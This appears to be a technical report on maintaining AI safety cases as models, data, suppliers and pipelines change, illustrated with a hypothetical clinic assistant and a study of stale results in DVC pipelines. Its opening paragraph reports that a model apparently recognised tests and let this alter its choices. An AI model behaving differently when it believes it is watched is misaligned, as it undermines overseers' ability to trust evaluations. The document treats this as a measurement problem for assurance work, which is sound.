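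Even a test on the right snapshot may not show how the model behaves in use, because the model may detect that it is being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses a measurement of this in the 5.2 card. Investigators used tools that read a model's internal states, and a judge model then scored each transcript. In 43% of transcripts, Mythos 5.2 appeared to treat the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about how the awareness changed the behaviour, so readers can't tell whether to adjust the results up or down. A trace link can't solve this problem, so the safety case needs a separate assumption, with its own evidence, that the model behaves the same way in tests and in use.

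### Links to documents that change

Most outsiders can't see a developer's test logs, so they usually link to its system card or risk report. These documents also have versions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came out on 9 June, and two days later a changelog listed corrections. Figures in three sections had been labelled Mythos although they showed results for Fable. The card had also given the effort setting for Fable 5's best result on Vending-Bench, a business simulation, as "max" instead of "high". Anyone who copied these details into a safety case on 10 June would have recorded the wrong configuration.

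Other corrections changed which system a result described. Anthropic amended the Mythos Preview card to say that some of its material "actually came from Claude Opus 4.6". In April Anthropic (2026) also clarified its risk report on Mythos Preview to say that its red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find weaknesses, had covered one key component of the monitoring system "rather than the full system". A claim about the whole monitoring system would then have lost some of its support, although no test result had changed.

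Anthropic deserves credit for publishing these changelogs, without which outsiders might not have noticed the errors. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found more information on model comparisons in Anthropic's card than in the OpenAI and Google cards it reviewed. Anyone who cites a system card should still save a copy, record its digest and check later versions for corrections.

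Some arguments also depend on an assessment of a different model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, reasoned that Opus 5 was no more capable overall than Fable 5, which Anthropic had assessed as posing very low alignment risk (the risk that a model acts on aims its developers did not intend). An Anthropic card for Fable 5 had at first rated this risk "low" rather than "very low", so the argument's starting point depended on the version of the document. By September, Anthropic had raised its current assessment from "very low" to "low", citing incidents in cybersecurity tests. The Opus 5 weights had not changed, but anyone maintaining the argument now had a reason to review it. Without a link from the Opus 5 claim to the Fable 5 assessment, they could easily miss the need for that review.

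### What an Inspect log records

A log of the test run gives much better evidence than a system card. Inspect is AISI's open-source framework for testing language models, and it writes a log for every run. If the clinic ran its dose test in Inspect, the log would include these fields:

| Field | What it would contain for the dose test |
|---|---|
| `model` | The name of the model that the test requested |
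| `task`, `task_version`, `task_args` | The test's name, its version number and any options |
| `model_generate_config` | Sampling settings such as the temperature |
| `dataset` | The name and location of the test set, and the number and identifiers of its items |
| `config` | Settings for the run, such as how many times to repeat each item |
| `revision` | The Git commit of the test code |
| `packages` | The version of Inspect and possibly of other packages |
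| `samples` | Each attempt, the model's reply, the score and a transcript of the steps in between |
| `results`, `stats` | The overall scores, the start and end times, and how much text the model processed |

The log therefore provides many of the fields in an evidence record automatically. The clinic can also compute a digest of the test messages from the stored samples.

Several of the other fields are less specific than they seem. The model field contains only a name, and whoever writes a test types the test's version number by hand. A Git commit leaves out any edits an engineer had not yet committed. The package list may not include every library on the computer, so the clinic should also record the digest of its container image.

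More seriously, the log may record a test of a different system from the one patients use. By default, Inspect sends its requests straight to a model. The clinic's output filter runs in a separate program, so a direct test would bypass it and produce something like the 40 failures instead of 1. To test the assistant described in C1, the clinic has to send the attempts through the same software as patients' messages. It also has to record the versions of that software, because Inspect receives only the replies.

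The log has no dedicated field for an argument node or a decision rule such as "pass if the 95% upper bound is below 1 in 1,000". But Inspect accepts extra metadata, so the clinic can put the node's permanent identifier and the missing digests there. Inspect doesn't sign the log, so the test server would have to sign it afterwards.

### When another company runs the model

Suppose the judge model for the dose test runs on a supplier's online service. If the supplier updates the model, the number of failures could change even though the clinic's assistant is the same, and one more failure would invalidate G3.

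Suppliers commonly offer two kinds of model name. The supplier can move a general name such as `judge-latest` to a new snapshot at any time, while a dated name such as `judge-2026-02-10` is meant to stay with one snapshot. (Both names are invented.) E2 should use a dated name. If the supplier returns the exact version with each reply, the clinic should record that version, even if it requested the general name.

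Suppliers eventually retire dated versions of their models. Before that happens, the clinic should run the old and new judges on the same stored replies and have a clinician read every reply on which they disagree. Once the old judge is gone, nobody can repeat the original measurement. A clinic whose assistant itself ran on a supplier's service would have to repeat E1 and E2 in full.

Access can also end suddenly. According to *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, a page by the software vendor Bike4Mind, Anthropic suspended access to both models on 12 June 2026, three days after launch, because of a US export-control directive. Anthropic said it was working to restore access. In the meantime, a company that had just based a safety case on either model could not use that model or repeat a test on it.

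A supplier may also change a model's behaviour without changing its weights. Fable 5 launched with a safeguard that made it less effective at helping people develop frontier language models. Willison (2026) points out in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* that the user would get no sign of this. By 11 June the changelog contained a reference to "the initial version" of these safeguards. A customer who had recorded only the model's name could not have linked a result to the version of the safeguard that affected it.

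Without a digest, a customer has to rely on weaker substitutes:

| Substitute | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Dated model name | The snapshot that the supplier promises to provide | Changes to filters or hidden instructions, and any broken promise |
| Version returned with each reply | That a general name has moved to another snapshot | Any change for which the supplier keeps the same version name |
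| Fixed probe test | That answers to a stored set of questions have changed | Rare changes, and changes on other subjects |
| Supplier notice | Planned updates and retirement dates | Changes that the supplier considers too small to announce |

A supplier could also publish a digest of its weights. But customers without a copy of the weights can't recompute it, so for them it would only be another version name.

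Probe tests are the only substitute that doesn't depend on what the supplier discloses. The clinic could send the judge the same 300 stored replies every morning and compare its verdicts with the previous ones. A language model's answers can vary from run to run, so the clinic first has to measure how many verdicts normally differ.

A probe can easily miss small changes to the judge. Suppose the judge normally gives the same verdicts every time, and an update changes 1% of them. If the changes fall at random, a probe of 300 replies has only about a 5% chance of missing them all. If the update changes 0.1% of verdicts, that chance rises to about 74%. For the 5,000 replies in E2, 0.1% is five verdicts, more than enough to reverse the conclusion about G3. Finding a difference is therefore a good reason to repeat the full scoring, but finding none is weak evidence that the judge is the same.

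The clinic should combine these methods. It can pin the judge to a dated name, run the probe daily, and have the new judge read all 5,000 stored replies whenever the probe or a notice reveals a change. It should also repeat the full scoring at fixed intervals, since the probe and the notices can both miss a change.

### How Lee and colleagues handle changing versions

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 112 studies to design templates for AI safety cases. The review looked for weaknesses in existing work, including evidence from evaluations with no stated quality criteria or traceability. The templates are reusable outlines of claims, arguments and evidence, and include a pattern for systems that developers keep updating and redeploying.

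They recommend conditional claims, which state the context, the limits of the developer's control and the assumptions about the model's abilities. In this form G3 might read: "With weights `9c41…`, configuration `03fd…` and output filter version 4, the assistant gives a drug dose in fewer than 1 in 1,000 attempts to elicit one." If the clinic changes the filter, anyone can see that the claim no longer describes the system in use. But the clinic then has to revise the claim at every release, so it may prefer to keep the versions in C1 and have G3 refer to them.

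Lee and colleagues also describe three connected tools. A Builder helps developers write versioned safety cases and update them after each round of design or testing. A Validator lets a regulator or accredited outsider check that the case is complete and the evidence is authentic. A Registry stores the approved versions so that oversight bodies can compare systems and trace changes. The clinic could use such a registry to look up which version of G3 an assessor had approved and what evidence supported it at the time of approval.

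They name several obstacles to keeping such a case accurate. The most important for the clinic is that a supplier may update its model without notice, so nobody can freeze the whole configuration after approving it. Another is that prompts, tools and ways of use affect how a model behaves. Some abilities appear only in tests that resemble real use, so an unchanged system can still turn out to have a risk that the original case left out.

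Many AI tasks also have no agreed right answers, so developers argue that a system is "no worse than" some existing one. Such a claim needs links to the versions of both the new system and the baseline. Otherwise a developer could compare a new release with a weak early checkpoint, as may have happened by accident with Mythos Preview, and overstate the improvement.

The Builder would handle the clinic's own changes well, because each new design or test gives it something to import. A silent update by a supplier would give it nothing to import, so the clinic would also have to feed in its daily probe results. Even then, the old safety case would stay in place after a change too small for the probe to detect.

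## Following links from a changed artifact to the argument

Cârlan, Gallina and Soima note in their review that two safety standards, ISO 26262 for road vehicles and UL 4600 for autonomous products, divide safety case maintenance into two phases. Engineers first work out what a change affects, then update the safety case. If the trace links are in place, a program can do much of the first phase.

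### The procedure

Suppose the clinic has a safety case for its current release and is preparing the next one. The program does the following:

1. Compare the digests of all the artifacts in the two releases, and list every artifact that someone has changed, added or removed.
2. Follow the lineage forward from each listed artifact to everything derived from it, and add those artifacts to the list. Continue until there is nothing new to add.
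3. Follow the trace links from the listed artifacts to the evidence, assumptions and context that depend on them.
4. Mark those nodes as suspect, and record the path that led to each one.
5. Move up from each suspect item of evidence to the claims it supports, and mark those too, as far as the top claim.
6. From each suspect assumption or context node, mark the claim it attaches to and everything beneath that claim, then move up as before.
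7. Give the marked nodes to a person to review.

The program needs the lineage of both the old and the new release. If the clinic removes its output filter, only the old release's records show that the dose test used the filter.

Following the lineage is more useful before the clinic retrains the assistant, when the clinic can use it to see that a change to the training data will require repeating two tests. After retraining, comparing digests is enough to reveal the new weights.

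Context nodes can produce many marks. C1, which identifies the deployed configuration, attaches to the top claim, so any new weights would mark the whole argument. If the recorded paths show that the program reached the coverage report only through C1, an engineer can clear the report's mark immediately, because the report doesn't depend on what the clinic deploys.

### How the planner chooses which tests to rerun

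The planner that Mukhopadhyay and Nalla describe has a narrower job, which is to select the checks to run again. In slightly simplified notation, it runs the set

K = ( {*k* : D(*k*) ∩ Δ ≠ ∅} ∪ {*k* : *k* has no valid record} ∪ T ) ∩ M,

where D(*k*) is the declared dependencies of check *k*, Δ is the set of changed artifacts, T is the checks triggered by events while the system is in use, and M is the mandatory checks. In words, the planner reruns a mandatory check if one of its declared dependencies has changed, if it has no valid record, or if some event calls for it. Results that have passed their maximum age have no valid record, so the rule covers them as well.

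If Δ contains an artifact that no check declares, the planner falls back to running every mandatory check. This is cautious but adds many steps. When Mukhopadhyay and Nalla replayed the histories of 714 public pipelines, the fallback raised the share of pipeline steps that had to run from 16.6% to 54.7%, because many commits change some code or settings file that no step declares.

The fallback can also miss a check that needs rerunning, because it applies only when no check declares the changed file. If the urgent-message test read a file that only the dose test declared, the planner would rerun only the dose test when that file changed.

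A more basic limit is that the planner only selects checks, and the clinic has none for assumption A1, that messages are in English and from adults. Even a perfect planner could rerun every test without bringing A1 to anyone's attention. The set T partly solves this if the clinic adds a check on who is writing to it and in what language. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* recommends that an AI safety case define such triggers in advance. Its examples are model updates, sudden gains in capability, changes in where people use the system, and new information about threats, which may not change the digest of any artifact.

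### Adding Spanish messages to the clinic's training data

Suppose the clinic adds 600 messages in Spanish to its fine-tuning data and retrains the assistant. Nobody changes the configuration file, the output filter or the tests.

| Node | Path from the change | What the clinic has to do |
|---|---|---|
| E3 (coverage report) | Fine-tuning data | Count the examples of each type again |
| E1 (urgent-message test) | Fine-tuning data, then tuned weights | Run the test again |
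| E2 (dose test) | Fine-tuning data, then tuned weights | Run the test again |
| C1 (deployed configuration) | Fine-tuning data, then tuned weights | Record the new weights' digest |
| G1 to G4 (claims) | Up from E1, E2 and E3 | Decide whether each claim still holds |
| A1 (English, adults only) | None from the training data | Decide whether the assumption is still true |

Retraining can change any of the assistant's behaviour, so the old results for English messages may no longer hold, even though the English training examples are the same. According to *Transfer Assurance*, current practice calls for a full assessment of the retrained model and a new safety case. *Transfer Assurance* argues that this effort should be more proportionate to the size of the change, but the clinic cannot show in advance that its change will have little effect.

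The links in row A1 lead to the registration rules and the monthly log of message languages, so the program will not reach A1 from the training data. But if the 600 messages came from the clinic's own patients, people have been writing in Spanish for some time, and A1 was probably false before anyone retrained the assistant. The log will lead the clinic to A1 if it recorded those messages, but otherwise someone has to notice the problem. The clinic should also link A1 to a count of the languages in the fine-tuning data.

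Rerunning the tests will not reveal the problem. Suppose the new weights again miss 18 of the 3,000 urgent messages, or 0.6%. All 3,000 are in English. If 5% of the urgent messages patients actually send are in Spanish, and the assistant misses 10% of those, the overall miss rate is

0.95 × 0.6% + 0.05 × 10% = 1.07%,

which is above the 1% limit in G2. The test passes and the claim is false.

The other evidence has the same weakness. E2's attempts to elicit a dose are also in English, and the output filter may not recognise "tome dos pastillas más" ("take two more tablets"). E3 could even look better. If the clinic requires 100 training examples per message type, a type with 60 English examples and 50 Spanish ones would pass, though the English examples alone would not be enough. With three new passing records, the release gate would approve the release unless someone had remembered to update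 the description of the intended use, which each record's context digest covers.

### Comparing artifact trees between versions

Researchers have tried several ways of tracing a change to the part of the argument it affects. *Leveraging Artifact Trees to Evolve and Reuse Safety Cases* (Ankit, Khoshmanesh and colleagues, 2019) presents Safety Artifact Forest Analysis (SAFA), which starts from a hazard and follows the trace links down through requirements, designs, code and tests to build a tree. SAFA builds one tree for the approved version of the system and another for the new version, then merges them into a "delta tree" that shows additions in green, deletions in red and modifications in blue. It also adds warnings and advice, such as a recommendation to inspect everything beneath a changed assumption.

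They tried SAFA on Dronology, a system for coordinating small drones, which grew from 49,400 to 73,591 lines of code between the two versions. One change resembles the clinic's problem with A1. The team had assumed a simulator was accurate enough to test flight plans. In the new version, the collision avoidance software sent drones velocities instead of points to fly to, and the developers discovered that the simulator didn't reproduce this correctly. SAFA couldn't discover this itself, but once the developers withdrew the simulations as evidence, it warned that the support for the safety requirement had changed.

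Ten people with industry experience took part in a user study. Each assessed six hazards, three with the delta tree and three with the old and new trees in separate windows. With separate trees, they found 80.6% of the potential problems. With the delta tree, they noticed every coloured change, and all but one preferred it. This is decent evidence that the display helps people see what has changed, but weaker evidence of whether they judged the changes correctly. The comparison also somewhat favours the delta tree, since its colours mark what participants had to find.

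Agrawal and Cleland-Huang (2023), in *Leveraging Traceability to Integrate Safety Analysis Artifacts into the Software Development Process*, connect the delta tree to the safety case through a fault tree, which breaks a hazard down into the events that could cause it. In their example, a drone must not enter restricted airspace. The old design checked for restrictions continuously during flight, while the new one checks only when the drone plans a new path, which uses fewer resources. The links lead from this design change to the fault "drone operates on stale restricted-airspace data" and then to the evidence in the safety case.

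A safety analyst then has to decide whether the new design is safe enough, because the program can't. The decision might depend on information that isn't in the fault tree, such as how often authorities close airspace during a flight. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang therefore propose asking developers to record their reasons, the alternatives they considered and the arguments for each whenever they change a design that links directly to a fault tree. They had built a prototype for collecting reasons for code changes, and left it to future systems to separate harmless changes from harmful ones automatically.

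### Using the type of change to remove false alarms

A program that marks everything connected to a change will give reviewers too much to read. Kokaly, Salay and colleagues (2017), in *Safety Case Impact Assessment in Automotive Software Systems*, tried to reduce the number of marks without missing anything. Their algorithm gives each node one of three marks:

- **revise**, if the node refers to something that has changed, so its wording may be wrong
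- **recheck**, if its wording is fine but it may no longer be true or valid
- **reuse**, if the change doesn't affect it

When a node is revised, the algorithm marks its immediate neighbours for rechecking, then moves upwards to the claims that depend on them. Kokaly and colleagues say they have proved that it misses no affected node. This result relies on the trace links being complete, and catching every affected node means raising many false alarms.

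Their example is a car's powered sliding door, which must not open above 15 km/h. A controller checks the speed before it powers the door, and a redundant switch independently cuts the power whenever the car exceeds that speed. When the designers remove the switch, the algorithm marks eight nodes for revision and four for rechecking. Kokaly and colleagues then describe six techniques for narrowing the results:

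| Technique | A false alarm it avoids | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Link to the component names within a claim | Revising a whole claim when only one of the components it names has changed | The claim's text separates names from other words |
| List which changes matter to each link | The door gains a third state, "stuck", but the claim is only about the door being open | An expert has listed the right changes |
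| Use the logic that connects claims | One of several alternative supports is in doubt, but another still holds | Any one of the supports is enough by itself |
| Separate rewording from rechecking | Someone renames the switch, so the text has to change but the claim is still true | The new name is consistent and doesn't clash with another |
| Ignore stronger evidence | Tests now show 100% accuracy, and the claim needs only 90% | An expert knows which changes make the evidence stronger |
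| Track integrity levels separately | A developer drops one test method, which lowers the claim's safety rating but doesn't make it false | The rules for these ratings in ISO 26262 |

The saving was calculated for only one technique, linking to names. It reduced the effort from 48 units to 28, counting two units for each revision and one for each recheck. The calculation uses one small example and assumed effort values, so it doesn't show how much time engineers would save. The algorithm also treats every claim as either true or false and ignores how confident anyone is in it. If one of two alternative supports is in doubt, the claim they support may still be true, but there is less reason to believe it.

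A list of the changes that matter would work for the clinic's configuration file but not for the model's weights, because nobody can say in advance which kinds of retraining are harmless.

Failing to recheck a claim when its evidence looks stronger could cause harm. If the retrained assistant missed only 12 urgent messages instead of 18, the support for G2 would look stronger, and the program would not flag the claim for review. The clinic would then skip a review in which someone might have remembered the patients who write in Spanish.

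*Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines* (Murphy, Viger and colleagues, 2025) extends this kind of analysis to families of related products. A product with 20 optional features can have more than a million versions, too many to maintain a separate safety case for each. Murphy and colleagues instead write one argument and label each part with the features it applies to. A single analysis then determines how a change affects every version, and its result for each version must match that of a separate analysis. They built a tool and demonstrated it on a family of medical devices.

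A supplier that sold the clinic's assistant both with and without the output filter could use the same idea. It would label E2 "with filter", so a change to the filter would not affect the argument for the version without it. Much of the rigour in Murphy and colleagues' examples comes from formal methods such as model checking, a systematic search through every state a design can reach, but a supplier can't do this with a language model.

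### Tags and formulas

The methods so far depend on someone having linked the changed artifact to the right node. In *Facilitating Change Implementation for Continuous ML-Safety Assurance*, Cheng, Doan and colleagues (2022) add a way to search for nodes. They record each item of evidence and each assumption in a database, with tags that describe its subject. An engineer considering a change can then query the relevant tags to find the nodes to examine.

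They also turn evidence and assumptions into measurements or formulas where they can, so that a program can test whether each one still holds. Their example is a driverless factory vehicle that uses a neural network to spot obstacles and brake. The safety case claims that braking for an obstacle that isn't there is only a nuisance, because whatever is driving behind will be able to stop. Leaving out a condition about the other sensors, the formula is:

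If *d*(*t*) ≥ *d*_B and the network gives a false alarm at time *t*, then *d*(*t*′) > 0 for every *t*′ from *t* to *t* + *t*_B.

Here *d* is the distance to whatever is behind, *d*_B is the longest distance it needs to brake, and *t*_B is the longest time the factory vehicle takes to stop. The formula expresses the assumption that a follower that keeps its distance never hits the vehicle in front. Its tags include "rear-agent" and "braking distance". If the factory bought heavier trucks, a search for "braking distance" would find the assumption even if nobody had linked it to the list of trucks.

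Cheng and colleagues built a research prototype that displays the argument as a tree and highlights invalid evidence in red. They don't report how often its searches find the right nodes. A search can find only what someone has tagged, and two people may choose different words for the same subject.

The clinic could tag A1 with "language" and "age", and the two test sets with "language: English". A search for "language" before the retraining would have found all three. The clinic could also replace the wording of A1 with a measurement, such as "fewer than 1 in 1,000 messages last month were in a language other than English". Checking this measurement is better than checking the log's digest, which changes every month whatever language patients use. The clinic would have to justify the limit.

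Safety cases used formulas before they were applied to machine learning. In *A Method to Formally Evaluate Safety Case Arguments*, Björnander, Land and colleagues attached formulas to claims about an airbag, which has to inflate within 50 milliseconds of a crash. Their program adds up the reaction times of the components along every path from a sensor to an airbag and checks that the slowest path is fast enough. If an engineer fits a slower sensor, the program reports that the claim no longer matches the design. Björnander and colleagues warn that many claims do not fit this form. Deciding what a set of test results proves needs human judgement, and most of the clinic's argument depends on test results.

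### Starting from a change in the inputs

The assistant's inputs can change before anyone changes a file, for example when a patient writes in Spanish. In *Automating Safety Argument Change Impact Analysis for Machine Learning Components*, Cârlan, Gauerhof and colleagues (2022) present a partly automatic method that starts from changes of this kind. It applies to arguments that the data used to develop a machine learning component is sufficient. When the range of inputs changes, the method traces the effects to other artifacts, including datasets and performance requirements, and recommends what safety engineers should do. They implemented it in FASTEN, a safety engineering tool, and demonstrated it on a pedestrian detector for automated driving.

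For the clinic, this would mean describing the assistant's inputs by message type, language and patient age. Adding Spanish would increase the combinations of message type and language from 12 to 24. The clinic could then see which new combinations had no training examples, that the urgent-message test covered none of them, and that it was unclear whether the 1% limit in G2 applied to each language or to all messages together. Comparing digests would not reveal any of this. But the method works only if someone reports the change. If the clinic's description of its inputs had no entry for language, Spanish messages would still fit it.

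*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) applies a similar idea to the most capable general models. STPA is a method for analysing how unsafe control of a system can lead to losses. The paper builds the safety case from the elements of this analysis. For example, each second-level claim is that the developer has prevented one particular loss. If an incident contradicts an assumption in the analysis, engineers can follow the links to the parts of the safety case that need revising.

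### Deciding whether a suspect claim still holds

A suspect mark on a node means only that a change has affected something the node depends on. *OntoGSN* (Bueno Momcilovic, Gallina and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this from a judgement that the node is wrong. It turns the GSN standard into a database that programs can query, for example to find every item of evidence in doubt or every claim whose context mentions a particular model. The argument's author should check any node flagged "in doubt" and must revise everything connected to a node flagged "defeated".

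OntoGSN automatically treats a claim as invalid if it relies on an invalid assumption, but it doesn't treat a claim as true just because an assumption is confirmed. This is sensible, since a true assumption is only one of the things a claim needs. A further rule goes too far by making a claim false whenever its assumption is false. If A1 is false, G1 has lost part of its support and the clinic has no evidence of how well the assistant sorts Spanish messages, but the assistant might still sort them very well.

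In *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025) propose sorting claims into valid, invalid and uncertain after a change, and estimating the cost of new evidence for each one so that engineers can decide what to do first. So far they have implemented only the design stage, in which a program rewrites part of the argument whenever certain verification results change. They tried it on a robot that inspects a nuclear store.

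Cheng and colleagues describe three possible outcomes of a review. All the evidence may remain valid, in which case the engineer only has to update the values recorded in the safety case. Some of it may be invalid but repairable, for example by collecting more data. Or the argument itself may have to change.

In their factory vehicle example, a claim can remain true after a change. Suppose engineers make the camera system process more frames per second. The frame rate appears in the safety case, so the program marks the claim that depends on it. The engineers can work out from the formula that the vehicle now detects obstacles sooner and travels less far before stopping, so the claim still holds and they only need to record the new frame rate. Cheng and colleagues add that the argument may have gaps, so it can be worth repeating some of the tests anyway. A faster frame rate could, for instance,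 overload the vehicle's computer.

If the engineers instead replace object detection, which draws a box around each obstacle, with semantic segmentation, which assigns every point in the image to a category, the new network can fail in different ways. It might label half a pallet as floor, but the old argument dealt with missing or misplaced boxes. New test results can't repair that argument, because some of its claims are about the wrong kinds of error. Cheng and colleagues expect that people will have to rework it.

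Following links helps least in this last situation. Kokaly and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm can show how a new component affects existing parts of a safety case, but not which parts are missing. Likewise, the clinic's procedure can mark G2 but can't identify a missing claim about Spanish messages.

Lee and colleagues suggest that developers of changing systems compare each new version with the last, using timestamped evidence with automatic links to earlier versions. This can help catch a decline, but it would not help the clinic here, because comparing the old and new weights on 3,000 English messages would show only that the assistant still handled English messages well.

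Once a reviewer has confirmed that A1 is false, the clinic has two reasonable options. The first is to add a program that detects the language of each message and sends Spanish ones straight to staff. The clinic would then revise A1 to cover only the messages *reaching the assistant*, which would be in English, and would need to link it to a test of the language detector. Most of the argument would stay the same.

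Alternatively, the clinic could let the assistant sort Spanish messages, which means changing the structure of the argument:

| Old node | New nodes |
|---|---|
| A1: messages are in English and from adults | A1: messages are from adults. C2: messages are in English or Spanish |
| G2: misses fewer than 1% of urgent messages | G2a: the same limit for English. G2b: the same limit for Spanish |
| G3: gives a dose in fewer than 1 in 1,000 attempts | G3a and G3b: the same limit for attempts in each language |
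| G4: training data covers 12 message types | G4: training data covers 12 message types in each language |

G2b needs its own test, with at least 300 urgent messages in Spanish even if the assistant misses none of them. The clinic can't take these from the 600 it has just used for training, so it must collect and label new ones. Until it has them, staff should read the Spanish messages themselves.

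## Undeclared dependencies in real machine learning pipelines

The clinic can trace a change to a claim only if someone has recorded every link in between. E1's record leaves out the file that lists which marks count as a miss, so the release gate would keep accepting an out-of-date count. In October 2026, Mukhopadhyay and Nalla examined 38,083 commits from 714 public machine learning pipelines to find out how common such gaps are. For each commit, they worked out which results the pipeline would have reused and whether anything those results depended on had changed.

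### How DVC decides what to rerun

All 714 pipelines use Data Version Control (DVC), which reruns only the steps that a change affects. Developers describe the steps in a file called `dvc.yaml`. If the clinic used DVC, the step that scores the urgent-message test might look like this:

```
score_urgent:
  cmd: python score.py outputs.json
  deps:
    - score.py
    - outputs.json
  outs:
    - urgent_test_result.json
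```

The files under `deps` are the declared dependencies. DVC also reruns a step if someone edits its command, as DVC's *Running pipelines* explains.

Suppose `score.py` also imports a helper file, `convert_marks.py`, and reads the list of marks that count as a miss from `miss_rules.json`. Neither file is listed under `deps`, so DVC will skip the step even if someone has edited them. DVC's documentation advises developers to write code that reads only from declared dependencies, but DVC does not enforce this.

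Ordinary software also has undeclared dependencies. *Detecting Build Dependency Errors in Incremental Builds* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports 1,635 missing dependencies across 240 commits to 12 C and C++ projects. *LaForge* (2021) cites a study in which more than two-thirds of the open-source programs analysed had serious errors in their build instructions.

### How the replay worked

Mukhopadhyay and Nalla searched GitHub and the code search engine Sourcegraph and found 3,524 candidate repositories, of which 2,130 had a `dvc.yaml` file in the main folder. They then excluded repositories that they could not download, that had fewer than two steps or ten usable commits, or that had no Python step they could analyse. Removing copies of the same project left 714. They fixed these rules before looking at any results. The pipelines were small, with a median of 4 steps and 23 commits.

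For this part of the study, a program worked out which steps DVC would rerun at each commit without running the pipelines. It compared each commit with the one before and applied DVC's rule, including later steps that use the output of a rerun step.

To judge whether DVC was right to skip the others, they needed a list of dependencies that didn't rely on what developers had declared. They built this reference list by static analysis, which examines code without running it:

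1. Find the script or notebook that the step's command runs.
2. Add every file in the project that the script imports, every file that those files import, and so on.
3. Search all this code for the names of configuration files in the project, and add those files.

The program ignored changes to comments and formatting, and it counted a change to a configuration file only if the step's code mentioned the changed setting. A stale reuse is a case where DVC would skip a step even though something on the reference list had changed in a way the program counted.

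### What each rule saves and what it misses

Under DVC's rule, the pipelines would have run 16.6% of their steps and reused results for the rest. No steps would have run after 71% of commits. But after 3.3% of commits, the pipelines would have reused at least one stale result. These commits came from 218 pipelines, or 31% of the total, and the median pipeline had none.

Mukhopadhyay and Nalla compared DVC's rule with four others:

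| Rule | When a step runs | Steps run | Commits with stale reuse | The same, counting software versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | After every commit | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Declared (DVC) | When a declared dependency changes | 16.6% | 3.3% | 13.2% |
| Declared and imports | Also when imported code changes | 18.4% | 0.4% | 10.5% |
| Declared, imports and environment | Also, for Python steps, when a file that lists software versions changes | 26.2% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
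| Fail-closed | Under DVC's rule, and whenever a file that no step declares changes | 54.7% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

Adding imported code to the dependencies eliminated stale reuse in 87% of the commits that had it and raised the share of steps run by only 1.8 percentage points. Across all 714 histories, that is roughly 3,800 extra runs, compared with about 174,000 extra runs for rerunning everything. The fail-closed rule, the planner's fallback from the previous section, did no better on stale code and required far more runs.

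Imports made such a difference because code caused 88% of the commits with stale reuse. In the latest version of each project, 54% of the steps that ran a Python script had at least one undeclared code file, and 6% did not declare the script itself. These gaps usually do no harm, because the undeclared file stays the same or changes together with a declared one, which makes the step run anyway. Developers therefore see few signs that a dependency is missing. For the same reason, adding imports causes few extra runs.

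Most of the remaining 0.4% comes from settings in configuration files, which a program can't find by following imports. Following imports would find one of the clinic's two missing files, `convert_marks.py`, but not the other, `miss_rules.json`.

A program that records which files a step opens could find undeclared file dependencies. *Build Scripts with Perfect Dependencies* (Spall, Mitchell and Tobin-Hochstadt, 2020) describes Rattle, a tool that does this for ordinary software so that developers don't have to declare dependencies. Rattle assumes that a command with the same input files always produces the same output. This assumption is false for a command that uses the current time, or for a test that sends a model's replies to a judge model on a supplier's service.

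Listing more files can also create extra work for developers. In *Code dependency improvements*, a discussion on DVC's forum, a user complains that editing a comment in a shared file causes DVC to mark every step that depends on that file for rerunning. The user then has to tell DVC, one step at a time, that nothing important has changed. This gives developers a reason to leave shared files off the list, and it suggests that a team using DVC might see more reruns than occurred in the replay.

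### Why software versions matter

About 12% of commits changed an environment file, which lists the libraries a project needs or describes how to install them. Static analysis can't determine whether a new version of a library affects a particular step, so Mukhopadhyay and Nalla counted these changes separately. The 13.2% in the table is based on treating every such change as relevant to every Python step. That is probably too high, since a project may add a library that only one step uses, but ignoring all these changes would be worse.

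*Reconstructing Subnational Labor Indicators in Colombia* (2025) estimates employment figures for each part of the country. Rerunning the project with every library fixed at its original version produced identical files. Using a slightly newer version of one machine learning library changed the estimated working-age population of a department (a large administrative region) by up to 38,900 people. The project now treats an upgrade of that library as a change of method.

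DVC does not detect such changes by itself. In the DVC forum thread *Declare python version and packages versions as dependencies*, fra-csl asked how to make it do so. The answer was to save the names and versions of all installed packages in a file and declare that file as a dependency. fra-csl preferred to pin the whole environment with Docker. The clinic has already done the equivalent by including the container image's digest in E1's record.

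Safety tests for language models also have undeclared dependencies. Chu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark of Benchmarks*, studied 31 benchmarks for jailbreaks, prompt injection and hallucination, and found that only 39% ran without modification. Some did not specify which version of OpenAI's Python library they needed, so they could stop working when version 1.0 came out. Each researcher then has to repair the code in their own way, so two papers that name the same benchmark may report results from different tests.

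### An audit of forty stale reuses

Static analysis can be wrong, so Mukhopadhyay and Nalla took a random sample of 40 commits with stale reuse and read the code.

| Finding | Commits |
|---|---|
| Real missing dependency, and the change plausibly altered the result | 14 |
| Real missing dependency, but the change was harmless | 22 |
| Mistake by the analysis program | 4 |

The missing dependency was therefore real in 36 of the 40. In the other four, a shared script contained the name of a results file but didn't read the file. Most of the harmless changes added code that the step didn't use, altered logging, or reorganised code without changing what it did.

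Some of the 14 serious cases resemble what could happen at the clinic. In one, a developer rewrote the system prompt for language model agents in a benchmark, and DVC would have kept the scores from the old prompt. In others, developers changed how a model generated its text or switched a text-cleaning step back on.

If 35% of stale reuses matter, about 1.2% of all commits reused a result that had plausibly changed. This estimate is rough because the 35% is based on only 40 cases, and the true share could reasonably be anywhere from 22% to 50%.

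### Evaluation steps were the most exposed

Mukhopadhyay and Nalla sorted the steps by words in their names and commands, such as "train" or "score". Of the evaluation results that DVC would have reused, 4.9% were stale, compared with 2.8% for training, 2.0% for data preparation and 1.7% for everything else. Evaluation steps made up 15% of all steps but 29% of the stale reuses.

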